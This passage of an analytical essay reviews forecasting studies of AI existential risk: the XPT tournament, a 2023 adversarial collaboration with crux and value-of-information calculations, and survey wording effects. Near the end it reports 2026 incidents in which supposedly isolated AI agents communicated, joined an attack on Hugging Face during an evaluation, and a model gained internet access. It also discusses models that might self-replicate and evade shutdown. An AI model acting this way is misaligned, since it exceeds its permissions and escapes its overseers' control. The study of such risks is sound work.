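The AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% in the last. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, and the ratio between the two medians fell from 12 to about 8.

The superforecasters lowered their forecasts, moving away from the experts, and the gap narrowed only because the experts lowered theirs by more. Karger doubts that persuasion explains all of the experts' shift, since news during the tournament may have reassured them. The change is statistically significant only if the forecasts are treated as independent, and they weren't, because the participants had been talking to each other for months. About 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were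 more likely to leave, the median could have dropped without anyone changing their mind. Karger guesses that the people who left wouldn't have moved much, and he sees more reason to worry that the dropouts hid some persuasion.

The organisers can't say how opinion changed on most of the nearer-term questions, because too few people gave both an early and a late forecast. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views on the long-run risks.

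The organisers had two puzzles. The practical one was why the experts' high estimates did so little to persuade the superforecasters, and the superforecasters' low estimates so little to persuade the experts. The scientific question that most puzzled them, according to *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), was why rational people who stood to earn money by persuading each other hadn't converged after months of debate. The work of Kartik and colleagues implies that people with different priors can reason perfectly and still disagree. But each group had some reason to treat the other's estimates as evidence. The superforecasters had better track records and the experts knew more about the subject, yet both groups behaved as if the other's advantage hardly mattered.

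### Rival explanations

Weak incentives are an obvious possible explanation for the persistent disagreement, and the organisers anticipated the problem. Three months before the tournament opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments were a poor fit for a subject with such slow feedback. Alexander isn't persuaded that incentives distorted the answers, because only 89 cents was at stake in forecasting 0.4% rather than 3%, too little for anyone to bother gaming. But so small a prize also gave forecasters little reason to put in effort. Weak incentives could explain why people kept the beliefs they arrived with, but not why those beliefs were so far apart to begin with.

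Karger and colleagues offer a psychological version of this explanation. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely the longer it would be before a wrong forecast could embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The pattern of forecasts is weak evidence, because someone who expects AI to look harmless until it suddenly becomes dangerous would forecast the same way. That expectation doesn't as easily explain why they overestimated other people's worry.

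The reciprocal scores partly support the same conclusion. The 20% of AI experts who best predicted others' answers gave a median estimate of 0.24% for AI extinction, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts, but that group had only five people. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been exchanging views with for years. The two groups predicted the experts' views equally well.

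Another explanation is that the experts didn't know enough about AI to be worth deferring to. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, wrote that he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, and the organisers say they recruited well-published researchers from leading laboratories. Still, a superforecaster on McCluskey's team could reasonably have doubted the experts' authority. Karger recalls exchanges in which an expert cited the estimates in *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion.

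Engagement was also uneven. McCluskey complained that the organisers had spread the persuasion effort too thinly across 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with someone who found it very mysterious how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject, and the man came to think the problem might be solvable. He presumably had other objections that they never discussed. People were tired by the time the mixed teams formed, and posting was optional. Karger, who read the discussions as an administrator, found some excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

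I doubt better engagement would have closed the gap, though it might have helped a little. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), few minds changed even among the most active participants, and a smaller follow-up study in 2023, with far more discussion per person, did no better.

The two groups also seem to have relied on different evidence. According to McCluskey, many superforecasters saw 75 years of hype in which human-level AI was always predicted to be about 30 years off, and recalled that the internet had done less for economic growth than enthusiasts predicted. People on the other side looked at how quickly AI models had improved as developers made them larger, and expected that to continue. The groups' growth forecasts reflected this difference. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than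 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

A survey after the tournament helps test how much expectations about AI progress matter. Respondents estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, supposing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or a transformation just as profound. Under this supposition, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, so the gap narrowed from a factor of 9 to a factor of 6. Most of the disagreement remained, which suggests that it concerns what AGI would do. When respondents instead supposed a year of 15% economic growth by 2070, the medians were 1% and 3%, a factor of 3 apart. These ratios are rough because fewer than 25 experts answered and the survey defined extinction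 more loosely than the tournament had.

### What the resolved questions showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four concerned AI performance. Three of these used benchmarks, namely MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. The fourth was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

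| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. The four results favour the experts' view of AI progress, but by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 obtained by multiplying the ratios. Multiplying them assumes that the results are independent, but all four reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than expected.

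The experts did worse than the superforecasters where change was slow. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters on both the climate technology and AI questions, which made them less accurate on climate technology but more accurate on AI. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups' accuracy was nearly identical.

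Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Forecasters score well on such questions by expecting little change, which is sensible for hydrogen prices, but their scores are little evidence of who would foresee an unprecedented event.

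The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This doesn't show that either side was right, and it leaves open whether accuracy on AI questions alone would be a better guide. Karger had expected an unclear result, because the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had made similar short-run forecasts.

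Other forecasts also look too low, as the benchmark forecasts did. In 2022 the superforecasters' median for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was about $65 million. By the summer of 2023 a leak had put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $63 million, and a year later Karger expected both medians to prove too low. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. That question is open for another three years, but given METR's finding about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress, 1% looks far too low.

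### What a miss about progress implies about catastrophe

The superforecasters were badly wrong about AI progress, and the survey after the tournament helps show how much correcting that error should change their estimates of AI risk. If they became certain that AGI will arrive by 2070, their own conditional credences imply that their median probability of extinction should rise to about 1%. That is more than four times their original estimate, but only half of the experts' estimate, which did not assume AGI by 2070.

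There are two objections to this calculation. First, AGI in 2030 might be much more dangerous than AGI in 2069 because there would be less time to prepare, and nobody asked the forecasters about early AGI separately. Second, the misses may reflect the forecasters' general habits. If someone gives 2.3% to an event that happens three years later because he relies too heavily on the past, he may have reached his 1% for extinction after AGI in the same way. The climate results are evidence against this second objection, because relying on the past worked well for the superforecasters there. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of them kept their forecasts.

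Alexander had put the chance of AI extinction at 33%. He could find no good excuse for ignoring the tournament's results, but he lowered his estimate only to 20–25%, still well above either group's. He leaned towards his own judgment because the arguments, as McCluskey described them, struck him as poor. Other critics object to using such figures to set policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* allows that the forecasts may be useful to academics and companies, but argues that governments can't justify costly restrictions on some people with numbers they can't explain to those people. The objection is strongest for the questions on which the two XPT groups disagreed most, since those have no past cases to count.

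### Where the disagreement lies

In the tournament, the two groups had different expectations about how fast AI would improve, but they differed more over whether AI would transform the economy and whether it would kill a great many people if it did. All of these disagreements are about *p* in the decision rule. The organisers didn't ask what share of the risk a given law would remove, or what it would be worth giving up to get that law.

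In surveys before and after the tournament, participants said how they would divide some resources among different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, and of the time of 100 new researchers, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI one (4% against 2.13%). Perhaps they thought that AI safety was short of money. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending on these risks, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear war first and AI second. So people whose estimates of AI risk differ eightfold can still agree on where to spend additional money. But participants gave up nothing of their own in dividing a fixed sum, and their answers don't show how much growth or liberty either group would trade for safety.

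Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the XPT forecasts of biological disasters to ask whether faster science is worth its dangers, and the answer depends heavily on which group's forecasts it uses. Karger advises running such calculations with both sets of forecasts and being unsure of the conclusion if it changes. For example, if a policy is worthwhile only when the probability of the disaster it would prevent is above 1%, the two groups should disagree about a policy to prevent extinction from AI, but both should favour one to prevent an AI catastrophe as the XPT defined it. Karger suspects that the groups would agree on many policies, such as making AI companies liable for harm, and that researchers may have spent too much effort on the probabilities.

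## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Some readers of the XPT's results suspected that the two camps had not spent enough time on AI, or had not met anyone who could argue the other side's case well. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller study of AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 22 people argued for eight weeks and changed their views very little. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

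The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement. The camps might not have understood each other, or they might differ in what they expect by 2030, in what they expect in the longer run, or in their broader outlook, beyond AI.

### Twenty-two people, eight weeks

The 11 sceptics came from the XPT, where they had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had struck the organisers or other participants as careful and cooperative. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The institute looked for the 11 concerned participants first through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and then more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. It wanted people who would give more than 10%, but three of those it recruited gave 10% or less.

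Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Carlsmith's definition is broader and could include AI systems taking permanent control while leaving a few billion productive people alive, which the study's definition excludes.

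The institute asked for three to ten hours of paid work a week. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Both groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

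### Whose minds changed, and why

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change, and one corrected a typing error.

The concerned group had 11 people, so its median was one person's answer. The same participant was in the middle at the start, at 25%, and at the end, at 20%, and explained the change by saying that people in positions of influence had begun to take the risk more seriously than expected. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and politicians and the public were reacting to it. Two more of the six who lowered their estimates also cited policy or public attention, including the one who moved furthest, from 60% to 30%. Only two gave reasons that sound like the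 results of argument or research. One had come to think an AI takeover might leave people alive, partly because of the forum discussions, and the other had found that early humans drove fewer related species extinct than expected. The sixth gave no reason.

The study had no control group, so nobody knows how the views of 22 similar people would have changed if they had spent those two months reading the news instead. The concerned group's shift is therefore poor evidence that adversarial collaboration changes minds, and it may overstate the effect of the conversations.

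The sceptics' reasons for changing their forecasts were more varied. One halved an estimate after deciding that it included a safety margin. Another doubled an estimate because most people's were higher. Aumann's theorem would lead us to expect this kind of deference, but hardly anyone else showed it. A third, who had started at 0.000001%, said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance of changing this forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic then realised that the present forecast must be too low and multiplied it by ten, having worked out during the conversation that a credence should equal the average of one's expected future credences.

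### Did the groups understand each other?

At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everybody is hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned participants attributed all of these points to them. The sceptics said the concerned participants believed that progress is fast, that competition makes developers careless, and that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) is an unsolved technical problem.

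A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post about the study noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned case left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. The omission may matter a good deal. Teshi, one of the concerned participants (all the names are aliases), observed that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to extinction, while the concerned multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to survival. Both sides get a small number, so most of the probability goes to whichever outcome a person treated as the default, before anyone has argued about the individual steps.

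Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement as the cause of the disagreement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because they judged the match between the lists themselves. A stricter test would have asked outsiders to guess which side had written each list. Three of the 11 concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people on both sides still thought the others misunderstood them. But lack of time is no longer a good explanation, since the sceptics' estimates hardly moved after a median of 80 hours.

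### Measuring a crux

For the second explanation, the participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute "flash" forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. All but one were to resolve by 2030. Participants gave their credence that the answer would be yes, and their credence in catastrophe if it was. The researchers used the other figures to calculate the credence in catastrophe if the answer was no.

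To rank the questions, the study needed a measure of how far an answer would move someone. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which information theorists use to compare probabilities. For a move from credence *p* to credence *q* it is

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = q \log_{10}\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_{10}\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Suppose that a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. *D* is then the improvement she should expect from moving from *p* to *q*, if *q* is the right credence. Let *U* be an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and *C* a yes answer to the crux. The value of information (VOI) is the expected size of the move:

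$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C) \,\|\, P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C) \,\|\, P(U)\big).$$

A crux scores well only if it would change the person's forecast a lot and has a fair chance of happening. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which holds the study's data, gives an example that scores zero. Eve, a sceptic, put the probability of catastrophe at 3%. She saw a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be behind at least half of the costliest cyberattacks and a breach would have killed or injured 100 people. If both happened, her estimate would still be 3%.

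The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because they thought that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. On *D* alone, though, the second change counts nearly nine times as much as the first. The study gets closer to its aim by also dividing each VOI by that person's maximum possible VOI, which is what they would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. On that scale, the first change counts about six times as much as the second.

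The value of discrimination (VOD) applies the same idea to two people. If their credences in catastrophe are *a* and *b*, the study measures their disagreement as

$$G(a,b) = D(a \,\|\, b) + D(b \,\|\, a),$$

and VOD is the disagreement they have now minus the disagreement they should expect once the crux resolves:

$$\text{VOD} = G(a,b) - \big[\,w\,G(a_C, b_C) + (1-w)\,G(a_{\text{not }C}, b_{\text{not }C})\,\big].$$

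The weight *w* is a compromise between the pair's credences that the answer will be yes: the geometric mean of their odds, converted back to a probability. A positive VOD means the answer is expected to bring the pair closer together, and a negative VOD means it is expected to push them apart.

A very good crux is possible in principle. Suppose Alice puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and at less than 1% if it didn't, but Alice thinks such growth is very unlikely and Bob gives it a 44% chance. Their whole dispute is about growth, so finding out by 2030 whether it had happened would almost settle it.

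### The best crux, worked through

The best real crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could devise ways to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Pairing each sceptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs. For 49 of them, this question, in its ten-minute or one-hour form, was expected to shrink their disagreement most.

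The researchers illustrate the result with the pair in the middle of the ranking, Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, at present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Evaluators find the three abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The odds of a yes are 0.176 for Blake and 0.460 for Yael. The square root of their product is 0.285, so *w* is about 22%. The pair's disagreement *G* is 0.493 now and would rise to 0.696 after a yes or fall to 0.401 after a no. Expected *G* is therefore 0.22 × 0.696 + 0.78 × 0.401, or about 0.466. The VOD is current *G* minus expected *G*, about 0.026, which is 5.35% of current *G* when calculated without rounding. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the 22.7-point gap and get a reduction of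 1.2 points. Weighting the gaps in the last column directly gives about 1.0.

The gain is so small partly because Blake would barely change his view whatever the evaluators found. He thought an evaluator might pressure a model, in artificial conditions, into behaviour that only hinted at a problem. When asked about a similar finding, he said he already considered some risk of this kind plausible, and that a limited scare might even help by alerting people to the danger.

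Almost all the movement would therefore have to come from Yael, but she can't expect her estimate to rise or fall on average. Weighted by her own 31.5% probability of an alarming result, her two possible estimates average 22.9%, which is where she started, so by her forecast the gap shouldn't shrink at all. Blake's probability is 15%, so he thinks she will probably see no such result and lower her estimate. By his forecast, the gap should shrink by 1.8 points on average. The expected narrowing comes entirely from their disagreement about what the evaluators will find, and the study's figure of about 1 point is a compromise between their two forecasts.

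Responses also varied widely beyond the two middle participants. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, gave the finding a 55% chance, while Flint, a sceptic at 1.1%, gave it 1%. Answering the question should remove 23% of this pair's disagreement. If the finding were made, Kim, a sceptic, would go from 0.02% to 5%, and Ume, who was concerned, would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that nobody sensible would run such a test on a dangerous system, so a model that showed these abilities without causing a disaster was probably well behaved.

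It is also unclear what would count as evading shutdown. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted the results on LessWrong, one reader objected that this part of the question could mean very different things. On the more demanding reading, a model built for specialised hardware would need the skills of a team of human engineers. If Blake had the easier reading in mind and Yael the harder one, part of their disagreement in the table is about what the question means.

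### What the other questions showed

The table below gives median answers for some of the other questions. The medians in a row may come from different people, so they needn't average out as one person's answers would.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptical: chance of yes | Sceptical: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
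| XPT superforecasters' median for AI catastrophe reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Major powers officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% / 21% | 0.3% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Enforced international pause of six months | 5% | 9% / 22% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
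| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 18% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% |

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people who already think as they do would change their minds. If the alignment researchers became less worried, the concerned would cut their own estimates by at least half, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs at all. One sceptic, Gus, explained that those researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so he wasn't sure that their change of mind should affect his. The concerned trusted the other side a little more, and would take some notice if the superforecasters became alarmed.

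The question about alignment researchers was also the one most likely to push the groups apart. Riley, who put catastrophe at 30%, gave a yes a 20% chance, and would drop to 15% on a yes and rise to about 34% on a no. Claire, a sceptic who put catastrophe at 0.0000001%, thought a yes very unlikely and wouldn't change her estimate either way. If she is right about the researchers, Riley will end up more worried than before. A question like this can widen a disagreement for the same reason that the METR question narrows one. The concerned group gave alarming news on the METR question, and reassuring news on this one, a higher chance than the sceptics did, and people who thought some news was possible move the other way when it doesn't arrive.

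Six questions had no value to the median person in either group, though they covered often-debated subjects. They included whether US growth would average 4% or more from 2023 to 2030, whether the government would require testing before release, and whether AI would write published review articles and popular apps. Wording may explain some of these results, but participants also said that 4% growth wasn't very surprising and that they couldn't tell whether it would be good or bad news.

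The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 18% if the US implemented at least five of twelve AI policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, and 28% if it didn't. The sceptics' medians were 0.10% and 0.14%. Both groups' medians were about a third lower with the policies, but this doesn't show that the groups agreed about the *r* of the decision rule, the share of the risk that a policy would remove. Most participants seem to have answered by imagining the whole world in which the laws had passed. Governments might pass such laws because something frightening had happened, or because they were generally competent, and either would change the estimate regardless of what the laws did. Asking what would happen if someone imposed the laws on the world as it is would have come closer to *r*.

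### The next thousand years

The groups agreed more on the longer-run questions. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. So the dispute in this study wasn't about whether such systems would arrive this century.

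The two groups disagreed largely about what would happen after advanced AI was developed, and how soon. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450 and three sceptics said never. The sceptics argued that the last few per cent of tasks might take a long time to automate, as they have in self-driving cars, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might decide not to use the systems widely. The sceptics gave that last possibility a 20% chance, and the concerned group gave it 4%.

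Participants also estimated the chance of at least one of three bad outcomes over the next thousand years: AI causing extinction, AI halving the population, or AI driving life satisfaction in the median country below 4 out of 10, from about 5.7 at the time of the study. The median estimate was 40% in the concerned group and 30% in the sceptical group, but the groups expected these outcomes at different times.

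| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as substantial evidence that the groups' disagreement shrinks over longer periods and with a broader definition of disaster. That describes the answers fairly, but it mixes two changes. Before 2100, the broader definition accounts for much of the narrowing, from a gap of more than a hundredfold on existential catastrophe to less than fivefold on bad outcomes. The sceptics' 7.6% consists mostly of misery, which they thought somewhat likelier than the concerned did. On an AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the medians were still 12% for the concerned and about 0.02% for the sceptics. Survivors in remote places don't explain the gap, because when asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity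 within five years, the concerned said 32% and the sceptics 1%.

Very long forecasts are also easy to make. Nobody has shown that people can forecast technology over 80 years, let alone a thousand, and a sceptic who feels unsure about the 29th century may reach 20% simply because eight centuries is a long time. Still, the timing fits what the sceptics said in discussion. James told a concerned participant that his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. This is useful to know because a person who expects trouble in 2250 has good reasons to oppose a rushed law in 2027 that don't depend on thinking AI is harmless.

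The one crux with a later deadline, whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, divided participants differently. The concerned group put the probability at 43% and the sceptics at 2%, and every sceptic's estimate was below every concerned participant's. But ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said neither. Two members of the concerned group, Vincent and Stella, reacted very differently. Vincent would set his estimate of catastrophe at 60%, because AI that can transform an economy can probably also destroy one. Stella would set hers at 1%, because the question excluded output from AI outside human control, so a yes would mean that people had built very powerful systems and kept control of them.

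### Worldview

The researchers attributed the remaining disagreement partly to general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of events rarely unfold as predicted. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that humanity would die out or that it would survive alongside something much more intelligent. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

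Commenters on the institute's forum post raised a good objection to calling this a difference in worldview. The study asked only about AI. If the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments on all sorts of subjects, they have a general habit of mind, good or bad. If they do so only for AI, it could be "special pleading for an idea they are attached to". Another commenter suggested that their position might explain their reliance on theory, since someone who predicts an unprecedented event has no precedents to cite, while someone who predicts that things will carry on can point to history. A third replied that this doesn't help the concerned participants' case, since long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong whoever makes them.

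The data can't settle this, but the institute could test it by repeating the exercise on a different subject and checking whether the same people rely on theory. Until someone does, "worldview" is mostly a label for the disagreement that the other three explanations don't account for. The best evidence for it is the distrust both sides showed when asked whose change of mind would count, and even that might reflect only each side's judgment of the other's arguments about AI.

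### How far the design can be trusted

The researchers checked how much their rankings depended on chance by resampling each group thousands of times, with some people repeated and others left out. The concerned group's top few questions stayed near the top. For the sceptics, the superforecasters question ranked above each other question in about three-quarters of the samples, and much of the order below it was due to chance.

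Ten minutes may also be too short for a question of this kind. One question was whether AI would cause two large disasters in succession, the second bigger than the first. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe, if that happened, was 37% in the flash round, well above their starting point, but 17% after about an hour's thought, below their starting point. One concerned participant said 90% and another 6%. With ten minutes, the sceptics gave a 15% chance that the US would implement at least four of Muehlhauser's policies. When they had an hour, they gave a 50% chance that it would implement at least five, although that is harder to achieve and the deadline was at most a year later. People could do the arithmetic, since only 13 of 647 sets of forecasts were incoherent or wildly implausible, but they hadn't settled on what they believed.

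People may not revise their estimates in response to news the way they say they would. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would change their estimates little, but three of them lowered their estimates during the study because policymakers were paying attention. If conditional credences are this unreliable, the 5% figure for the best crux could be too high or too low.

The study recruited almost no one with views in the middle, so the size of the gap between the groups partly reflects the organisers' choices and doesn't show how opinion is spread among experts in general. Open Philanthropy's staff supplied or approved many of the concerned participants, and its researchers would also rule on whether AI had caused a catastrophe. To reduce the danger of bias, the organisers planned to draw half the panel from staff who work on long-run risks and half from staff who work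 on global health. But critics of AI risk arguments who distrust the whole network around Open Philanthropy would probably not accept the panel's verdict. Concerned people from outside that network, such as academics and engineers who came to the same worry in other ways, might also have produced different cruxes.

### Checking the cruxes in 2026

The organisers chose all these questions in spring 2023, when the best systems mostly answered one prompt at a time. Most of the questions run to 2030. They can resolve yes early, but most can't resolve no early, so any early tally will make the world look more eventful than the participants expected.

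The clearest early yes is on the question of whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both the Hilbert and Millennium lists. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers still has to agree that the key pieces came from the AI, but it seems very unlikely to refuse.

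The sceptics had given such a proof a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. By their own account, it should hardly change either group's estimate of the risk. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe was 0.12% with the proof and 0.10% without it, while the concerned group's was 20% with it and 24% without. The institute can now test whether these conditional estimates predict how people change their minds by asking the same 22 people for their estimates again. If the proof has substantially changed the sceptics' estimates, their 2023 answers were a poor guide to what would change their minds.

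The question about disabling a power-seeking system is harder to judge. Qualifying behaviour includes hacking by an AI on its own initiative. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 joined the attack. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days after one of them gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Whether either episode counts depends on whether the agents were acting on their own initiative and whether a pause is an attempt to "disable" a system. The participants' forecasts don't settle this, because nobody asked them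 what kind of event they had in mind.

METR's report on the break-in doesn't settle the study's best crux either. The answer will be yes only if an evaluator concludes that models can do all three things, including evading shutdown in the wild, and hacking a website is at most part of that. But the deadline is four years off, and Yael's 31.5% forecast of a yes looks a good deal safer than the median sceptic's 1%. If the answer is yes, Blake and Yael should end up further apart than they were in 2023, because her estimate of the risk would go to 30.5% and his to 0.22%.

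The question names five alignment researchers: Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Anyone could ask them today, without waiting until 2030, whether their estimates have halved.

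## Whether stated probabilities are firm enough to compare

If one of those researchers said 20% in 2023 and says 10% now, she may have changed her mind, or she may have answered a slightly different question. Similarly, part of the gap between the concerned and sceptical groups may come from wording or definitions, and part from people who had no number in mind until they were asked.

### What wording does to an estimate

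AI Impacts tested this in autumn 2023 by surveying 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those it contacted (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It gave random subsets of the respondents different versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Mean | Median |
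|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing this outcome | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the probability of extinction from loss of control can't be higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances in general. Yet respondents gave it a higher median, 10% rather than 5%, and a mean about a fifth higher. The medians were also 10% and 5% in 2022, when about 150 people answered each of these two versions, so this probably isn't a fluke. The doubled median does exaggerate the effect. The share of people who gave at least 10% varied only between 41% and 51% across the wordings, but because people answer in round numbers, a shift of that size can move the median from 5% to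 10%.

Adding a deadline made little difference here. But *The case for reducing existential risk* reports that the median American's estimate of the chance of extinction from climate change fell from about 1 in 3 to 1 in 100 when the question specified 50 years.

Nearly all the respondents also answered a broader question, in which they assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. That category is at least as wide as extinction, and respondents were assuming very powerful AI, so the figure should if anything have been higher than 16%. Perhaps people assign a lower probability to a disaster when they also have to assign probabilities to the other outcomes.

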